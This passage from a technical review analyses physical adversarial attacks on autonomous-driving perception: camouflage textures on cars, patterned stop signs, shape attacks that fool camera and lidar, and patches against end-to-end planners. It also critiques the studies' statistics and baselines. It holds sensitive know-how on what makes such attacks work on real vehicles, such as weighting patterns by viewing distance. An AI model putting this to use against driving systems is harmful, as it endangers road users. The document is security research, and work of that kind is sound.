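The highest success rate therefore comes from nine runs, after more than half the runs on that path were excluded. So many were probably excluded because all 48 frames of a static view are almost the same picture. If the detector misses the plain object in one frame, it misses it in nearly all of them, and the score is zero. On an orbit, it usually finds the object from at least a few angles.

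The exclusions also changed the mix of objects, because all 14 concern the bench, car, bicycle, motorcycle or traffic light. The nine runs left in the elevated view probably include few of these, so part of the difference between the camera paths may come from the objects.

In tests by Phute and colleagues, attacks succeeded about as often on the two orbiting camera paths (22 of 40 runs, 55%) as on the two static views (14 of 26, 54%), but much less often on the flyover (4 of 20, 20%). The flyover's mix of angles and distances is a plausible cause, since one pattern has to work both when it fills much of the frame and when it is small. These counts only partly support the paper's conclusion that static views are the easiest to attack and that success declines as the path becomes more complex.

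### What 86 runs can support

To separate the five factors, Phute and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of success from the properties of each run. They measured its fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\ln \mathcal L_{\text{model}}}{\ln \mathcal L_{\text{null}}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{model}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the 86 actual outcomes, and $\mathcal L_{\text{null}}$ is the probability under a model that gives every run the same 46.5% chance. The study then removed one factor at a time and recorded how far $R^2$ fell. The study calls this fall "variance explained", although the fall measures loss of fit, not a share of variance.

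Even a meaningless factor improves the fit a little, because the model can adapt to accidents in the data. With $k$ possible values, the usual approximation puts the average gain from a meaningless factor at $(k-1)/(2\,|\ln\mathcal L_{\text{null}}|)$. Here $\ln\mathcal L_{\text{null}}$ is about −59.4, which gives the third column:

| Factor | Share of fit | Average share for a meaningless factor | p-value |
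|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 8% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 3% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 7% | 0.84 |
| Attack algorithm | 2% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 2% | 0.75 |

The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the factor had no effect. Object type is significant at any ordinary threshold. Camera path is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not at 0.01, the threshold after a standard correction for testing five factors. The gains from weather, algorithm and detector were each slightly smaller than the average gain from a factor with no effect.

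That does not prove these three have no effect. Each kind of weather averages fewer than ten scored runs. If an attack succeeds in five runs out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%, so the study could detect only very large differences between kinds of weather. The same goes for the detectors, where success was 56% for Faster R-CNN, 48% for DETR and 38% for YOLOv11. Phute and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from that order, but elsewhere they write that attacks reached the same success rate in all nine kinds of weather, which a non-significant test cannot show.

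The model also has many predictors for the amount of data. The five factors need 26 predictors (one fewer than the number of values for each factor), but there are only 40 successes. That is about 1.5 per predictor, and a common rule of thumb is ten. Runs with traffic lights always succeeded and runs with hydrants never did, so an ordinary logistic regression would push the coefficients for both towards infinity. Phute and colleagues prevented this by penalising large coefficients, which makes the fit stable. The p-values are only approximate, because they come from a standard test that assumes no penalty and many more runs.

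The model assumes that the effects of object, camera path and weather are additive, so it cannot show whether, for example, fog matters for a distant bicycle but not for a nearby bus. Phute and colleagues state that estimating such interactions would need more runs.

### Six surfaces on one car

For the retest, Phute and colleagues used the Audi e-tron and the detector DETR to compare plain paint, random noise, the published CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA textures, and their own optimised texture. They tested all nine kinds of weather from the static elevated view, and the four other camera paths at clear noon. The paper's text describes the view in the weather test as frontal, but its scores at clear noon differ from those in the separate frontal test, so the elevated view must be correct.

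| Condition | Plain | Noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
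| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static frontal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the last four | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

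Phute and colleagues describe their texture as weather-invariant because it scored 0.00 in all nine kinds of weather. However, the camera and car stand still, so the 48 frames in each condition are almost identical, and each zero is closer to one observation than to 48 independent ones. The near-identical frames also make the scores nearly all or nothing. Of the 45 weather scores for the five altered surfaces, only three lie strictly between 0.10 and 0.90, and all three are from rain, where the drops change from frame to frame.

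According to Phute and colleagues, the true boxes were DETR's own detections of the plain car. Plain paint should therefore score 1.00 everywhere, but it scored 0.89 on the flyover. Until they explain the difference, a plain-paint score of 1.00 at night or in heavy fog is weak evidence that DETR detected the car well there.

### The random-noise control

The noise texture is a control for how much any strange surface would achieve. It scored 0.10 or less in five of the nine kinds of weather, including 0.00 at night and in heavy fog, so an optimised texture could hardly do better in those five. Averaged over all nine, noise scored 0.42 and CAMOU 0.49, so the published attack did worse than the control.

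Phute and colleagues do not investigate why noise works so well in the dark. Dim light may hide cues such as windows and wheels, so that DETR relies more on whether the bodywork looks like a car's. Because noise works in the dark too, only the results in light rain, light fog and medium fog support the claim that ALLUDE's texture keeps its effect in new weather. In those conditions, noise scored 0.53, 1.00 and 1.00, while the optimised texture scored 0.00 in all three. This difference is a real effect of optimisation, but it was measured from one camera position.

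On the three paths where the camera moves (the flyover and the two orbits), RAUCA is the only attack that beats noise. It averages 0.54, compared with 0.76 for noise, 0.81 for FCA and CAMOU, and 0.83 for ALLUDE's texture. ALLUDE's texture beats noise on the four-path average only because of its result on the static frontal view.

Zhou and colleagues had found something similar when they tested RAUCA in CARLA. DAS, an earlier attack that paints only part of the car, was weaker than random colours on all six detectors. FCA beat random colours by 0.07 on YOLOv3 but not on Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.654 with FCA and 0.652 with random colours. Random colours also varied widely in their effect, lowering Deformable DETR's score from 0.780 to 0.581 but Dynamic R-CNN's only from 0.784 to 0.670.

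Plain and noisy patches can also help as controls. A plain patch shows the effect of covering part of an object, and a noisy one adds the effect of an unfamiliar pattern. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes grey, white and noisy patches, whereas *ALLUDE* compares its textures only with noise and plain paint.

### Making a texture for the weather, or taking it into new weather

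In the configuration study, Phute and colleagues optimised each texture in the same weather in which they scored it. The retest used a texture optimised at clear noon and scored it in all the other conditions. If $L(x_v,w)$ is the score in weather $w$ of a texture optimised in weather $v$, the configuration study compares values of $L(x_w,w)$. For a painted bus, the relevant score is $L(x_v,w)$, because its texture stays the same when the weather changes.

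An invented example shows how different the answers can be:

| Texture | Score at noon | Score in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised at noon | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Optimised in fog | 0.7 | 0.1 |

An attacker who has to choose one texture loses most of the effect when the weather changes. Testing each texture only in the weather it was optimised for misses this loss, because the result is 0.1 both times. The small share for weather in the configuration study means, at most, that the optimiser could find a working texture about as easily in one kind of weather as in another.

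Even that reading assumes that the Mitsuba frames contained Unreal's rain and fog. If they did not, the bad-weather runs unintentionally tested textures that had been optimised in clear conditions.

The better evidence on changing weather comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used thousands of images from many angles. Their attack, RAUCA, became stronger when they optimised it in varied weather instead of one default condition. They also credit the varied training weather for the robustness of RAUCA's later version. These findings make it doubtful that a texture optimised at clear noon is weather-invariant in general.

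The same distinction applies to camera paths. In the configuration study, 13 of 20 textures optimised along the tight orbit succeeded there with half the full colour budget. The e-tron texture had the full budget but was optimised from one static view, and it scored 0.76 on the tight orbit. The comparison is loose because the objects differ, but it suggests that the training views limited the e-tron texture more than the software did.

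### Does the direct link make stronger textures?

RAUCA outperformed ALLUDE's texture on the four other camera paths, although ALLUDE's direct link between Unreal and Mitsuba was meant to improve on learned renderers such as RAUCA's. RAUCA averaged 0.46, about half the score for plain paint, and ALLUDE's texture averaged 0.71, about a quarter below plain paint.

Zhou and colleagues optimised RAUCA on images from many angles and distances in varied weather. Phute and colleagues optimised theirs only from the elevated view at clear noon, and the weather test also uses the elevated view throughout. They had access to DETR's gradients, while RAUCA was optimised against YOLOv3 and had to transfer to DETR. RAUCA still did better on the moving paths, so the variety of its training views probably outweighed the disadvantage of attacking an unfamiliar detector.

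If the e-tron run started from noise, as the 100 sampled runs did, panels that the camera never saw would have stayed noise, which would also have added to the loss. From behind, the car would then look much like the noise control. This is consistent with the wide orbit results, where the car and the control both score 0.95.

These results neither support nor refute the view that the direct link produces stronger textures. A fair test would optimise one texture through each renderer, with the same views, weather and detector, and score both in Unreal. Phute and colleagues have not published such a test. They argue that the retest preserves the known ranking of the published attacks, with RAUCA strongest and CAMOU weakest, and cite the RAUCA paper for that ranking. But in that paper, Zhou and colleagues compared RAUCA with DAS, FCA, DTA and ACTIVE, not with CAMOU.

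### Benchmarks made of still images

Phute and colleagues write that benchmarks with static viewpoints cannot reveal the effect of camera motion. They name two such benchmarks, one of which is *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the largest benchmark of physical attacks in CARLA discussed here so far. *PADetBench* uses 7,200 rendered images for each attack, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. It tests 23 attacks on 48 detectors, always alongside matching images of the plain object and of one with random noise.

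A grid of eight viewing directions leaves 45 degrees between neighbouring views, so it misses a texture failure confined to a narrow range around 20 degrees. ALLUDE's tight orbit has 96 frames, so the camera moves less than 4 degrees between frames. Lou and colleagues tested R-PGA on CARLA images that also form a grid, but with finer spacing in height, using ten camera pitches from level to vertical.

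The benefit of a continuous path is smaller than Phute and colleagues suggest. DETR and the other detectors process each frame separately, and mAP ignores the order of the frames, so a set of stills from the same positions would get the same score. Only a sequence can show whether the misses are consecutive. A detector that misses the car in 20 of 40 frames could miss every second frame, so that the car keeps reappearing, or miss the last 20, so that the car vanishes as the camera gets close. Phute and colleagues report one score per path, which does not distinguish between these cases.

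Other work went beyond single views before ALLUDE. Boloor and colleagues recorded whole drives in CARLA in 2019. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) divided its CARLA dataset into a discrete part for all-round coverage and a continuous part for examining particular scenarios in depth.

Lian and colleagues found large differences between detectors, with the YOLO series, EfficientNet and RTMDet among the most robust. In Phute and colleagues' ALLUDE sample, the choice of detector explained under 1% of the fit. Lian and colleagues tested finished textures on detectors they were not made to attack, whereas Phute and colleagues made a new texture to attack each detector. The findings are compatible because a detector can resist textures made for older models and still be fooled by one made for it.

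Both studies found people harder to attack than most vehicles. In PADetBench, average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for pedestrians. PADetBench attributes this difference to the attacks, because those on people mostly used flat patches and those on vehicles were designed in 3D. But ALLUDE's attack on the pedestrian used the 3D model and still succeeded only one time in ten, which flat patches cannot explain. This makes it more likely that people really are harder targets for surface patterns.

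*CARLA-GEAR*, a 2024 benchmark by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, placed flat patches on roadside billboards and the back of a truck, then put the camera at random positions nearby. The viewpoint therefore varies between images, but the images do not form a continuous camera path. For each of ten scenes, the team rendered 50 test images with the adversarial patch, 50 with a random patch and 50 with no patch. They used the same random seed for each set, so the images differ only in the patch, which isolates its effect.

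Nesti and colleagues found that weather had little influence on the attack, but they tested only cloudy and clear conditions at noon and sunset, plus soft rain at noon. They left out night, fog and heavy rain because the detectors' training data did not include them. Their result therefore doesn't cover the conditions in which the noise texture alone defeated DETR. They also used flat patches beside the road, so their result is not evidence about textures that wrap around a car.

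### Why a score needs a plain-paint baseline

Raw attack success rates are especially misleading when the weather varies. In this invented example, a camera takes 100 frames of a car in each of two conditions, and the detector makes no false boxes:

| | Clear noon | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car found | 98 frames | 40 frames |
| Car with random noise found | 90 frames | 31 frames |
| Car with adversarial texture found | 49 frames | 30 frames |
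| Raw attack success rate | 51% | 70% |
| Loss relative to plain paint | 50% | 25% |

The texture harms detection less in fog than at noon, even though its raw success rate is higher in fog. It makes the detector fail on 49 more frames at noon but only ten more in fog, and noise would have caused nine of those ten failures too. The mAP@50 falls from about 0.98 to 0.49 at noon, and from about 0.40 to 0.30 in fog.

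A success rate can include the baseline too. Lian and colleagues define theirs as one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score, which gives the last row of the table. mAP still has the advantage of needing no confidence cut-off, because it uses the ranking of all the boxes. If a texture lowers the confidence for a car from 0.9 to 0.45 in every frame, the success rate is 100% with a cut-off of 0.5 and zero with a cut-off of 0.4.

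Because mAP ranks detections by confidence, the same fall in confidence leaves it unchanged if there are no false boxes to compete with the car. Lian and colleagues prefer average recall as their main measure because one minus recall is the share of objects missed, however many false boxes there are. In Nesti and colleagues' billboard scenes, mAP hardly moved even where the patch visibly disturbed the detections. They suspect this was because CARLA's labels are very detailed and some objects were partly hidden.

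## From rendered images to real vehicles and driving decisions

A texture that hides a car from a detector in a simulator can fail on a road in two ways. It may lose its effect when printed and photographed by a real camera. It may also still make the detector miss the car in some frames but cause no accident, because the rest of the driving system compensates for those misses.

### Losses in printing and photography

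The shaded-paint formula, $p=s\,x+h$, uses the colour $x$ that the attacker computed. A printer can produce only some colours, so part of the pattern comes out wrong. Researchers measure this with a non-printability score, which Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, write as

$$\text{NPS}=\sum_k\ \min_{c\in C}\ \lVert x_k-c\rVert$$

where $C$ is the set of printable colours. The score adds up each texel's distance from the nearest printable colour. Suppose a printer's greys run from 0.10 to 0.85. Two neighbouring texels of 0 and 1 come out as 0.10 and 0.85, which gives a score of 0.25 and cuts their contrast from 1 to 0.75. Hull and colleagues give a version that multiplies a colour's distances from all the printable colours, so an exact match with any of them makes the score zero. An attacker can add such a score to the loss, but the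 restriction can weaken the attack, as PGA's colour penalties did.

Gloss adds the term $h$, which changes as the observer moves. Di and colleagues chose a matt film because it reduces $h$, but the film does not reduce the effects of shade or dim light.

The print resolution an adversarial pattern needs depends on its distance from the camera. At 20 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide covers a width of 40 metres, or about 3 centimetres per pixel, so finer detail blurs together before it reaches the detector. At 5 metres, a pixel covers less than 1 centimetre, and a coarse print becomes visible. Enlarging a pattern from a 1:24 toy car to fit a real one turns each millimetre into 2.4 centimetres. Image-enlarging software can sharpen the result, but the detail it adds is typical of ordinary pictures and was not optimised against a detector.

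The camera then alters the image again by setting the exposure from the whole scene, applying a tone curve, suppressing noise and compressing the file. Movement also blurs the pattern. A camera that passes a parked car at 15 metres per second with an exposure of 1/250 of a second travels 6 centimetres while the shutter is open, which smears each point on a surface 5 metres away across about eight pixels.

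### A camouflaged Peugeot

Di and colleagues covered the bodywork of a Peugeot 307 with an adversarial texture. They present their study, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, as the first quantitative test of a full-coverage texture on a real car. Lou and colleagues had already tried PGA on a full-size car in 2025.

The texture on the Peugeot came from an earlier project that had optimised it for a different car model, with YOLOv3 as the target. To fit it to the Peugeot without optimising it again, Di and colleagues matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, resized the pattern region by region, smoothed the joins and enlarged the result from toy-car scale.

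They took 394 daylight photographs of the car with and without the film. The car faced each of the four compass directions in turn, and the photographers walked round it at two distances and also took pictures from a roof about two storeys up. They ran six detectors without retraining and ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.25.

| Detector | Missed, plain car | Missed, camouflaged car | AP50, plain | AP50, camouflaged |
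|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | 98.80 | 94.06 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | 98.67 | 95.93 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | 99.04 | 97.21 |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | 99.50 | 98.50 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | 97.40 | 92.00 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% | 99.50 | 98.43 |

SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the car less often with the camouflage than without it. Di and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in light and camera positions during the week between the two sets of photographs. If those changes could lower a miss rate by three points, they could also raise one by as much, which is about the size of the camouflage's apparent effect on YOLO11 and RT-DETR. The effect is clear only for YOLOv5 and probable for YOLOv8, both of which are related to the detector that the texture was made to fool.

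Average precision changed even less. When Di and colleagues averaged it over stricter overlap thresholds, it rose with the camouflage for YOLOv8 (from 87.9 to 88.4) and for RT-DETR (from 88.3 to 90.7). They also did not photograph the car in random colours, so the optimisation may have contributed less than the increase for YOLOv5 suggests.

They compare these results with tests in simulation and on a toy car. Miss rates for plain paint differ widely between the three sets of results, so the table gives the share of plain-car detections that each detector lost when the car was camouflaged.

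| Detector | Simulation | Toy car | Peugeot |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 43% | none (it missed fewer) | 14% |
| YOLOv8 | 48% | 13% | 6% |
| RT-DETR | 58% | 45% | 3% |

The drop from the first column to the last is large but has several possible causes. In simulation, YOLOv5 missed 29% of the cars in plain paint, compared with 4% in photographs of the real car. The rendered images were therefore much harder, and a car that the detector barely finds is easier to hide. The car also changed. The drop could be smaller if the texture were optimised for the Peugeot and tested in photographs as difficult as the rendered images.

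Di and colleagues blame the stretching and cropping of the texture, the enlargement, the printing, the light and the material. They also suggest that detectors trained on very many photographs rely more on shape than on surface pattern. They did not test these causes separately. Some of their photographs support the explanation about shape, since the windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered and the detector often still found the car, but with less confidence (for example, 0.74 instead of 0.90).

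Di and colleagues' results for light and angle are weaker evidence. In 200 photographs taken from late afternoon to twilight, YOLOv5 missed the camouflaged car 7.6% of the time, Faster R-CNN 0.5% and SSD never. They conclude that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail. However, they took no evening photographs of the plain car, and SSD and Faster R-CNN did better on the camouflaged car in the evening than on the plain car by day, so the evening photographs must have been easier for some other reason. But in Phute and colleagues' simulated dusk, even random noise hid a car from DETR almost completely. The effect of low light on real cars therefore remains uncertain.

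In photographs taken from a drone, the detectors classified the car as a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. Di and colleagues took 26 of these photographs but report neither a miss rate nor a comparison with the plain car from above. That comparison matters because a detector that Liu and colleagues checked in CARLA also classified a car in its original paint as a mobile phone from overhead. Di and colleagues do not report the ground and rooftop views separately, so their data do not show how results differed between those angles.

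### Why one missed box rarely matters

In many driving systems, a tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. A planner then chooses a path and speed that account for the tracked objects, and a controller steers and brakes.

A typical tracker starts to track an object after the detector has found it in $H$ consecutive frames, and drops it after $R$ consecutive missed frames. Between detections, it predicts the object's position. With $R=6$ and 20 frames per second, the tracker keeps an object through gaps of up to a quarter of a second.

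If an attack makes the detector miss an object in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the object in six particular consecutive frames is one in a million. That chance rises to 12% at a miss rate of 70%, and to 89% at 98%. A texture with a high average success rate can therefore have little effect on driving. However, real misses are unlikely to be independent. If the detector fails in every frame from a certain angle, an attack with a modest average miss rate can still cause a long run of consecutive misses.

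The distance at which the misses occur also matters. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. If the detector finds a stop sign at 25 metres and the tracker keeps it, the car has time to stop even if the attack hides the sign at 40 metres or at 10 metres.

### Stop signs that detectors miss and cars obey

Ningfei Wang led two studies that measured this effect for road signs. In the first, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE). They filmed each sign at the roadside from 45 to 4 metres away and recorded how often four detectors found it in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the recorded rates.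 The simulated drive therefore included real losses from printing and the camera.

At speeds from 25 to 35 mph, none of the five pairings of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign in conditions where the system stopped reliably for an ordinary one. The most successful attack, RP2 against YOLOv2, had an average success rate of 71.2% in the videos.

That average is misleading for a simpler reason than tracking, which is that it counts distances beyond 20 metres as successes for the attack, although YOLOv2 never detected even the plain sign at those distances. By the same calculation, a plain sign would have a success rate of 66.4%. For FTE against YOLOv5, the success rate is 41.0% with the pattern and 26.0% without it. Much of the apparent gap between fooling the detector and affecting the car therefore came from leaving out this baseline.

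Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways, under the name SysAdv. The first change concerns EoT. Earlier attackers sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, but a sign looks small for most of the approach and large only at the end. If a sign of width $L$ stands at distance $D$ and the camera's focal length is $f$, its width in the image is $s=Lf/D$. A car at steady speed $v$ that records $\eta$ frames per second starts at distance $D_0$ and has recorded $F$ frames by the time the sign reaches size $s$:

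$$F=\Big(D_0-\frac{Lf}{s}\Big)\frac{\eta}{v},\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta Lf}{v\,s^2}$$

The number of frames at each size falls with the square of the size, so a sign 30 pixels wide should get four times the weight of one 60 pixels wide. The second change restricts the optimisation to the distances that matter for braking, from where the detector first finds an ordinary sign down to the car's shortest stopping distance.

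| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original pattern | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from ten simulated drives with new printed signs, and the 10% result also needed a smoothness penalty. Slow approaches were the hardest to attack because a slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the pattern has to keep working until the car is closer to the sign. The two changes worked much better together. Averaged over the six rows, the violation rate was about 20% with the new size weighting alone, 28% with the new range alone and 72% with both.

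With other tracker limits and gentler braking, the original FTE pattern did cause violations, in 18% of drives at 35 mph, compared with 98% for SysAdv. Some of those violations may not have come from the attack. Stopping from that speed at the gentler rate of 3.4 metres per second squared takes about 36 metres, and at that distance YOLOv5 detected even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames.

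Collisions also occurred in an average of 47% of simulated drives with an older attack on pedestrian detection, printed on a T-shirt, and in 82% after the redesign. Wang and colleagues' finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore covers only stop signs under one set of conditions. Their collision table doesn't include an ordinary T-shirt, so it is unknown how much of the 47% was due to the attack.

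### Attacks on cars that people can buy

An attacker targeting a commercial car has neither the weights of its perception model nor its tracker settings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, tested on one car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they borrowed or rented. They used the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks to make patterns against each of two public detectors, then put the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign.

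The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two combinations worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the developers of the three attacks had reported for transfer between research models. High success on research models poorly predicted success on these cars, but commercial systems are not immune, because anyone could repeat the two successes with a printed pattern.

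Wang and colleagues investigated why and found that three of the cars store detected signs by location. They put a sign in a car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had stood. The display still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work throughout the approach, while one that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

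They turned this into a measure for hiding attacks, called SysHA:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

where $d$ is the distance at which the car can first see the sign, divided into $n$ segments, and $f_i$ is the attack's success rate in segment $i$. The speed is $v$, and $t$ is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, its average is 50% but its SysHA is zero. A false sign would succeed every time under the same conditions.

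Applying the formula to measurements on research detectors reduced RP2's success rate from 56.8% to 6.6% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%, even with full access to the model. When transferred to other models, SIB's hiding attack succeeded 12.4% of the time and its false-sign attack 64.2%. This difference matters for textures because some also produce boxes around objects that do not exist. In a system with a long memory, these false boxes could cause more trouble than the missed car the attacker intended.

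But memory does not fully explain the failed attacks on the four cars. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the two successful attacks were on a car that has it. The patterns may not have transferred to most of the cars' detectors.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An approach from 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with 3 seconds at 35 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign, and a pattern hides it in any given second with a probability of 0.9, SysHA is 9% at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. An attack that failed on the roof might therefore succeed at normal speed. The formula treats the seconds as independent, so it exaggerates the difference if a pattern tends to work or fail for the whole approach.

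### Lidar and objects that fool two sensors

A lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser light it sends out. It records an object's shape, and paint barely affects it. Many driving systems combine lidar with cameras, so the lidar may still detect a bus that a texture hides from the camera. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two results, since a system that reacts when either sensor finds an obstacle is much harder to fool than one that needs both.

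*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on both sensors that changes an object's shape instead of its paint. The researchers built differentiable models of the camera image and the lidar measurements, then moved the corners of the object's mesh until neither perception model detected it. They targeted models from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, using a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in.

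The attack counted as successful only when both models missed the object, so no rule for combining the two outputs could have recovered it. In 100 real driving scenes per object, the attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases, although it moved each corner by only about 3.4 centimetres on average. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 8% of cases, so the effect came from the optimisation. An attack made for one pair of models worked on another pair about 75% of the time.

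In a simulator, Apollo drove at 30 km/h towards the altered cone and hit it in all 100 runs. It stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Both sensors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker had no detections to retain.

The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a lidar round a 75-centimetre cube. The lidar model detected the plain cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in one of 108. After losing access to the car, they tested both sensors on a small printed cone in the laboratory. The models detected the plain cone in 19 of 20 positions and missed the altered one in 18 of 20. They assumed full knowledge of the models. They did not drive a full-size car at a full-size cone, or test systems that use radar or merge the sensors' data inside one neural network.

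These results undermine the idea that a second sensor makes a car safe from physical attacks in general. They are much less informative about painted vehicles, because the attacker had to build a new object, and the objects were small. Lidar remains a serious obstacle to an attack that uses a texture on a bus.

### When the car's reaction changes the attack

In a closed-loop test, when the car brakes or swerves, its view of the object changes. Sarva and colleagues (2023), in *Adv3D*, measured how much this matters. Their system shares its name with the NeRF attack of the same year but works on lidar alone and changes the shape of other vehicles on the road. It searches a range of realistic body shapes, each described by a few numbers, using Bayesian optimisation with 100 simulated drives per scene. The scenes are reconstructed from 100 stretches of recorded highway driving.

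They optimised shapes either in open loop, with the car following its recorded path, or in closed loop, with the driving system controlling the car throughout. They scored both sets of shapes in closed loop. Jerk, in the table, is the rate at which acceleration changes, and a higher value means a rougher ride.

| Vehicle shape | Average precision | Jerk (m/s³) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
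| Original | 88.2 | 0.331 | 0.194 |
| Optimised in open loop | 88.3 | 0.337 | 0.207 |
| Optimised in closed loop | 80.1 | 0.401 | 0.265 |

For this driving system, the shapes optimised on a fixed path (open-loop) had almost no effect once the car could react. On a second system, open-loop shapes slightly improved perception but still raised jerk from 0.315 to 0.424, nearly as much as closed-loop shapes did (0.431). The advantage of closed-loop optimisation therefore depends on the system under attack. Sarva and colleagues report comfort rather than collisions, so their results are stronger evidence of a less comfortable ride than of a dangerous one.

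Another of their experiments compared attacks with different aims in ten scenes. An attack on detection alone lowered average precision the most, from 88.7 to 69.6, but disturbed the driving least, raising jerk only from 0.294 to 0.310. An attack on the planner raised jerk to 0.434 while lowering average precision only to 86.7.

Most of the textures described so far were optimised using fixed camera positions and scored on detection alone. Yang and colleagues' 2020 road patterns are a partial exception because they were scored on driving offences.

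### End-to-end and reasoning models

Newer driving systems often replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with one neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. Such a network may have no explicit tracker to fill in objects missed in some frames, but it also has no single list of bounding boxes that an attacker could remove objects from.

*Off the Rails* (2026) describes a printed-style patch that attacks four such planners in scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. On one representative drive, the patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A patch with a random texture left all four collision rates unchanged, so the optimisation mattered. But these percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so each increase may represent just two more collisions. The experiment's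 attack success rate was uninformative, because the random patch scored 100% against one planner without causing any extra collisions.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) covers closed-loop attacks on models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on which part of the system they targeted. Some attacks made a drive look safer, because the model was already heading for a failure and the disturbance pushed it onto a different path. One model, Alpamayo 1.5, often left the road without any attack. Collision counts therefore need a benign baseline, just as counts of missed boxes do. These results concern sensitivity to disturbed inputs in general and do not establish that a painted vehicle would have the same effect.

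Closed-loop scores can also be hard to interpret because they combine several measures. In *AD²* (2026), which describes tests of attacks on two end-to-end models in CARLA, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for offences. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle scores $80\times0.6=48$. A car that hits nothing but stops for a false obstacle after 48% of the route gets the same score.

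Like textures, hostile driving by nearby vehicles can make these models crash. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD among vehicles that manoeuvred in hostile ways. The models did markedly worse, with at least one collision despite an attempt to swerve. An attacker with a car could do this without needing a detector's gradients.

### Overstated danger or weak attacks

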